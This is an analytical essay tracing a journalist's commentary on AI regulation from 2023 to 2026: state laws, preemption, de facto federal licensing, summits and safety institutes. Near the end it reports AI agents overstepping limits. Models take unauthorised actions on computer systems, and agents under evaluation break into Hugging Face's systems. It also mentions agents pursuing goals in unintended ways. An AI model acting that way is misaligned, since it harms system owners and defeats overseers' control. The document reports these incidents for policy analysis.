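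SB 53 also complicates Kahn's objection to state rules. When a company publishes a safety protocol for California, people everywhere can read it, so one state's transparency law works much like a national one. Kahn had predicted a similar effect for SB 1047, and a single state law that everyone follows doesn't create a patchwork. His objection is more convincing for rules about testing and release, because two states could require incompatible tests of the same model, and a developer can't easily build a different model for each state.

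Opponents of state AI laws want federal law to override them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A bipartisan draft by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

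In 2024, Kahn wanted national rules in place of state ones. This position is easy to confuse with support for pre-emption, which on its own removes state rules without replacing them. Pre-emption was still in dispute in December 2026, when a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate debated it at an event covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

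### Licensing without a licensing law

In June 2026 the federal government started to control the release of frontier models, though not in the way Kahn had hoped. An executive order early that month said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. But on 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to disable both for all users. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later.

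Kahn said in the headline of his 16 June issue, *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026), that the US has a licensing regime but "just doesn't want to admit it". In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026), published on 2 July, he described the system as almost completely ad hoc, with officials apparently inventing opaque rules as they went. He thought the episode had done lasting damage because customers had learned they could lose access to an American model overnight. Many were now looking at open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese.

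In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also described the arrangement as licensing in practice. Fortune's *Tech regulation* listing includes a July headline quoting Microsoft's Brad Smith on "regulation without transparent or complete rules". So by 2026 Kahn and Microsoft, one of the companies he had accused of insincerity, were making much the same complaint. What Kahn wanted in 2024 requires both a federal decision-maker and published rules that companies can follow in advance.

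### What kind of national regulator?

Kahn returned to this question on 21 July in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). FINRA is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, who fund it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar for AI. The leading laboratories would fund a body to test frontier models, which they would at first submit voluntarily at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, they could become compulsory for any model sold in the US. Kahn credited the idea to Hassabis, but Thomas had proposed it in April and Google had adopted it in June.

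Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Kahn had doubts, mainly because FINRA has a reputation for going easy on the firms that fund it. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm counted at least 13 that should have qualified. Kahn also pointed out that a body with power over commercial sales could not stop a foreign government from building a dangerous model for its own military.

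SB 1047 was stricter about the conflict of interest. Its board had a seat for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Kahn concluded that the FINRA model might be "the closest thing we are going to get" under the current administration, though it was far from the regulator he had asked for two years earlier.

By August, Kahn was defending regulation in general. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He also said that an agency would create queues of models waiting for approval and give China an advantage. The accusation was close to Kahn's own complaint about OpenAI in 2023, but Kahn now answered that San Francisco has food safety rules and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that large chains may find the rules easier to meet, but said the public is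 better off with them.

The comparison with restaurants shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is little help in predicting how many AI developers would survive. Building a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so a few added costs might matter less to the number of competitors, or a delay might matter much more. Kahn replied to Sacks's point about China by saying that the country already has stricter rules than the US on labelling AI-generated content. That doesn't quite answer Sacks, who was talking about testing and approval before release. Kahn made a stronger point when he noted that the US won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

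Kahn's September issue described a sudden change of mood after warnings from AI company employees had dominated the news for a week. Regulation had mostly stalled for years, but he now found the air "electric with possibility". *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) reported that technology leaders still disagreed about who should regulate advanced AI. By October, Democrats had put forward "a plethora" of ideas, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

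Three major proposals were under discussion by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

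These proposals are much closer than the FINRA plan to what Kahn asked for in 2024, and the power to block a model goes further than the amended SB 1047 did. But Kahn wanted a national regulator instead of state laws, and these proposals would add one on top of them. Each proposal would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

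## What did Kahn make of White House action, AI summits and safety institutes?

In *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge*, Kahn (2023) told readers not to expect much from the safety promises seven AI companies had made at the White House four days earlier. He wrote that the companies were already doing some of what they had promised, and that the government could do little except publicly shame a company that broke its promises. By the following year he was calling for a regulator and thought the new AI safety institutes needed more power.

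### The seven companies' pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, among other things, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). They also agreed to publish what their systems could and could not do. Independent experts would do some of the testing, but Kahn pointed out that nobody had said who they would be, who would vouch for their independence or what tests they would run.

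He also warned that the pledges left out every model then on the market. They covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted by Ee and O'Brien in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, so they did nothing to stop people from using GPT-4 to write malware or misinformation. That is true, but the limit makes sense for a promise to test models before release, which is no longer possible for a model that is already out.

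Kahn's main example was a promise about models' weights, or trained parameters. The companies said they would protect unreleased weights from theft and release weights only deliberately, after considering the security risks. But Meta was already publishing weights deliberately, and the full weights of its first LLaMA model had leaked online, allegedly through a research partner. Kahn asked Meta how its promise fitted with its support for open models. A spokesperson repeated the company's usual argument that openness spreads the benefits of AI and lets a wide community find and fix weaknesses, and said Meta had tested LLaMA 2 for safety.

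Kahn expected Meta to say that it had considered the risks and then keep publishing. On that reading, the promise required Meta only to consider the risks. It did not address the problem of removable safeguards, which Kahn had raised in May when discussing licensing. He now called that the fundamental problem with open-source AI and thought the Biden administration had not fully faced it.

The promise was even weaker than Kahn suggested. He wrote that another leak like the first would clearly violate it, but he also described it as covering only models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals, and neither LLaMA model was. The promise did not stop Meta from publishing the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model a year later.

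Paul Scharre of CNAS was kinder in the think tank's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calling the promises "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding rules. He and Kahn mostly differed over how much credit companies deserve for making a promise before the law requires them to keep it.

### Biden's executive order

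President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of the pledges legally binding. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that SB 1047 later used. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models could help someone design a pathogen.

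Among its other provisions, the order required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, and federal agencies to write guidance on testing models and labelling AI-generated content. But it gave the government no general power to stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly in its tests. The order also called for a Commerce Department report on open-weight models. In July 2024 the report answered Kahn's question about them, recommending that the government monitor the risks but not restrict publication for the time being.

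President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which was easier than undoing a law would have been. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reporting a regular requirement but had not finished it.

Kahn does not seem to have judged the order in a signed essay. The best guide to what he thought was missing is *Elon Musk’s $6 billion xAI fundraise shows he’s serious* (Kahn, 2024), published on 28 May, while the order was still in force. Two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had just argued in The Economist that AI companies could not govern themselves because too much money was at stake. Kahn agreed, and wanted a regulator with the expertise and authority to make sure companies weren't building systems that posed extreme risks. He had in mind systems that were too capable, such as those that could help make biological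 weapons, as well as systems that weren't capable enough, such as those that give dangerous medical advice.

He added that slowing AI development slightly, or making it harder to release open-source models, would be "a price worth paying". A year earlier he had suspected OpenAI of wanting a licensing rule because it would hurt open-source rivals. He now accepted some of that harm. The two positions are compatible, since a good rule can also benefit OpenAI, but his priorities had moved towards safety.

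The White House went back to voluntary testing in 2026, but this time officials did not plan to publish their framework for vetting frontier models before release, Fortune (2026) reported on 4 August. Only companies that might take part would know the details. In 2023 Kahn had identified public shaming as the government's only real means of holding companies to their word, and shaming is hard when the public can't read what a company promised.

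### From Bletchley to Seoul

Kahn wrote about the international AI summits in *The Paris AI Action Summit was a fork in the road* (Kahn, 2025) on 11 February, after attending the third. He described the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as "a decidedly sober affair". Representatives of 29 governments met executives from the few leading AI companies, mostly to discuss how to prevent catastrophe. The countries agreed to identify AI's risks and work together on them.

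In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would find and reduce serious risks, and when they might decide not to develop a model. Transformer reported that the signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu, and that 27 countries and the EU had agreed to work on "severe risks". Governments also agreed to build a network of safety institutes, according to Newsday (2024).

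The headline of Fortune's news story, *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024), was more dramatic than the agreement deserved. The companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a level that each company would set for itself, but they had not promised to build a switch. Most of the big American signatories had published a framework by the time of the Paris summit, so the promise did change what the public could see. But it was still voluntary, and a company could rewrite its framework when it became inconvenient.

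Interest was already falling by the Seoul summit, which drew far fewer people than Bletchley, according to Semafor. Kahn's issue on the opening day led with Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Fortune's archive, and he did not mention the summit when he called for a regulator a week later. In his Paris issue, he describes the Seoul commitments but doesn't assess them.

### The party in Paris

France dropped the word "safety" from the name of the Paris summit and called it the AI Action Summit. Safety became a small part of "Trust in AI", one of the summit's five tracks. Kahn compared the event to a festival, with corporate side events and a late-night dance party at the foreign ministry. He found it hard to reconcile President Macron's urging everyone to go "faster and faster" with predictions by executives at leading AI companies that human-level AI would arrive within two to five years.

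Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the lack of safety measures in the final declaration "a recipe for disaster". Kahn went a little further and wrote that the declaration did not mention safety. It did so briefly, praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noting the promises companies had made there. But it added no new promises, so Kahn was right about the substance.

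In her opening address, Macron's envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot, dismissed worries about existential risk as "science fiction". Kahn replied that empirical evidence of a risk of losing control of AI was growing. When people used the models of the day as agents, which act on a user's behalf, the models could pursue their assigned goals in ways the user never intended.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks loss of control is purely imaginary. It doesn't show that AI poses an existential risk, though, because an agent that cheats at a task is a long way from one that could threaten humanity. Kahn had also used language similar to Bouverot's a year earlier, when he called killer-AI scenarios "a staple of science fiction" in his essay on the EU's AI Act. Agents had improved a lot since then, which is a good reason to change one's mind, but he didn't tell readers that he had changed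 his.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Kahn thought the declaration's references to diversity and to "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI were "trigger terms" that guaranteed the Trump administration would not sign. Britain did not sign either, "apparently to avoid any risk of antagonizing" Washington. By Kahn's count, 61 other countries signed, including China. He suggested that the outcome suited Macron, who could claim to lead a third way between the Americans and the Chinese.

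Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris suggests that the disagreement was about more than the wording, though the wording may well have mattered too. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill innovation, accused companies that asked for regulation of trying to lock in their own advantage, and told other countries not to partner with authoritarian regimes. An administration with those views might have refused to sign a joint declaration with China however it was worded.

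The British government, unlike Kahn, said it stayed out because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. If that was the real reason, Britain thought the text did too little about serious dangers, an objection close to Tegmark's and far from Vance's. Kahn's "apparently" shows he was inferring a motive. His inference is reasonable, since governments rarely admit to avoiding a quarrel with Washington, but he should have given readers the official reason as well.

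### The case for a wider agenda

France had good reasons to broaden the summit. Bias, inequality and lost jobs affect people now, and countries without a frontier laboratory have little to contribute to a meeting about frontier models. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped plan Bletchley, said it was exciting to see what the French team had done "in blowing it up". More than twice as many countries signed the Paris declaration as attended Bletchley.

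The wider agenda also brought in people who had played little part in the earlier debate. Kahn described a panel on which Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, and the union leader Christy Hoffman asked for workers to have a say in how companies use AI. Airbus chief Guillaume Faury objected that AI changes too fast for multi-year labour contracts. Kahn thought both sides had a point and wondered whether they could work together outside contract negotiations.

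Kahn never wanted governments to focus only on catastrophe. In July 2023 he wrote that work on controlling future superintelligence should not come at the expense of dealing with present harms. So his complaint about the Paris summit was probably that it pushed safety aside, not that it added other subjects.

The summit's results also weaken the French case, because giving up the focus on catastrophic risk did not produce firm commitments on everyday harms. The summit did create a foundation with $400 million to fund AI in the public interest, which is a real achievement. But a new coalition on sustainable AI had no clear targets, and union leaders complained that there were no concrete steps for workers. Announcements of €109 billion for AI in France and €200 billion for the EU overshadowed all of this.

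Kahn returned to the theme two months later, under a headline about AI safety getting "increasingly short shrift".

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported the outcome for Fortune in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* and noted that the summit was the first of the series in the Global South. Goldman (2026) filled in for Kahn that week, writing *What OpenAI's OpenClaw hire says about the future of AI agents*. Kahn's next issue, on 24 February, was mainly about tariffs, according to Fortune's listing, but Fortune also filed it under India, so it may have included an item on the summit. Kahn does not seem to have written a signed essay on the summit.

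### The safety institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes hired technical staff to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and to develop better tests. Neither could force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

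Kahn wrote in February 2024 that the British institute was for the most theoretical AI risk, meaning the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. That description was too narrow, because the institute was also studying cyberattacks, weapons, the safeguards on existing chatbots and AI's effects on society, and some of those risks were already practical. Kahn was impressed by the people it had hired from universities and companies such as Google DeepMind.

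By May Kahn was more positive about the idea. He called the two institutes, particularly the British one, "a step in that direction" (towards a proper regulator), but said they needed more power. One argument against this is that companies may be more open with scientists who can't punish them, so an institute that also rules on the release of models might learn less about them. Kahn did not discuss this, but one possible answer is to separate the two roles, as many countries do in aviation, where accident investigators are independent of the authority that certifies aircraft.

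Neither the British nor the American institute got the power Kahn wanted, and both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British change narrowed the institute's work towards serious dangers, which makes Kahn's 2024 description more accurate than when he wrote it, but by 2026 those dangers were much less theoretical. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that evaluators from the British institute were testing Anthropic's Mythos model during one of the most serious of that summer's incidents, in which Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on computer systems. Anthropic then tightened its requirements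 for outside testers.

### Waiting for a "freak out moment"

Several safety experts told Kahn in Paris that international talks might not progress until there was a "freak out moment", in which increasingly powerful AI agents caused harm or perhaps just showed how easily they could. Some thought it might come within a year. Kahn had expressed a similar worry in July 2023, when he wrote about the film *Oppenheimer* and hoped that governments would not need a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima and Nagasaki before they acted. He thought that because superintelligence did not yet exist, there was time to prepare, but politicians were harder to persuade.

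In July 2026, about 17 months after the Paris summit, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The independent evaluator METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The break-in was the kind of event the boldest experts had predicted, though it came later than they expected.

Kahn concluded from the incident that it was "imperative" to have a regulator that could investigate such cases and compel companies to turn over evidence. OpenAI had let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but it gave them only six days on site, confined them to one part of the incident and did not give them access to the model mainly responsible. About 10% of the agents' logs no longer existed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft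 manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

OpenAI might have had good security reasons for keeping an unreleased model away from outsiders, but an official investigator could work under secrecy rules. Kahn's argument is also more modest than his 2024 call for a regulator that monitors companies closely. Even people who oppose requiring approval before release might accept investigations afterwards.

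At a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina in early September, the United States was reportedly seeking support for "Carolina Principles" that would discourage countries from creating new AI regulators. Kahn was asking for almost the opposite in the same issue. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, was meanwhile warning G20 finance officials that AI-aided cyberattacks could destabilise the financial system.

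Talks between the United States and China made some progress. In Paris, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had said it was hard to be very optimistic about the two countries cooperating on AI safety. Before their leaders met in September 2026, Beijing demanded evidence that American companies faced comparable safety and auditing rules. The leaders reached no AI deal, according to the title of a Fortune video, but *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported plans for regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. After the leaders met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026).

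The break-in doesn't account for all of this. In May, two months before it, Kahn had reported that Washington was becoming more open to regulation, and Anthropic's Mythos model had already raised fears about cyberattacks in April. The American position at the G20 also shows that a frightening incident doesn't automatically make a government want more rules.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's G20 presidency in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Disclosure and independent checks are close to what Kahn wanted after the Hugging Face attack, but an agreement on principles would not by itself let anyone demand a company's logs.
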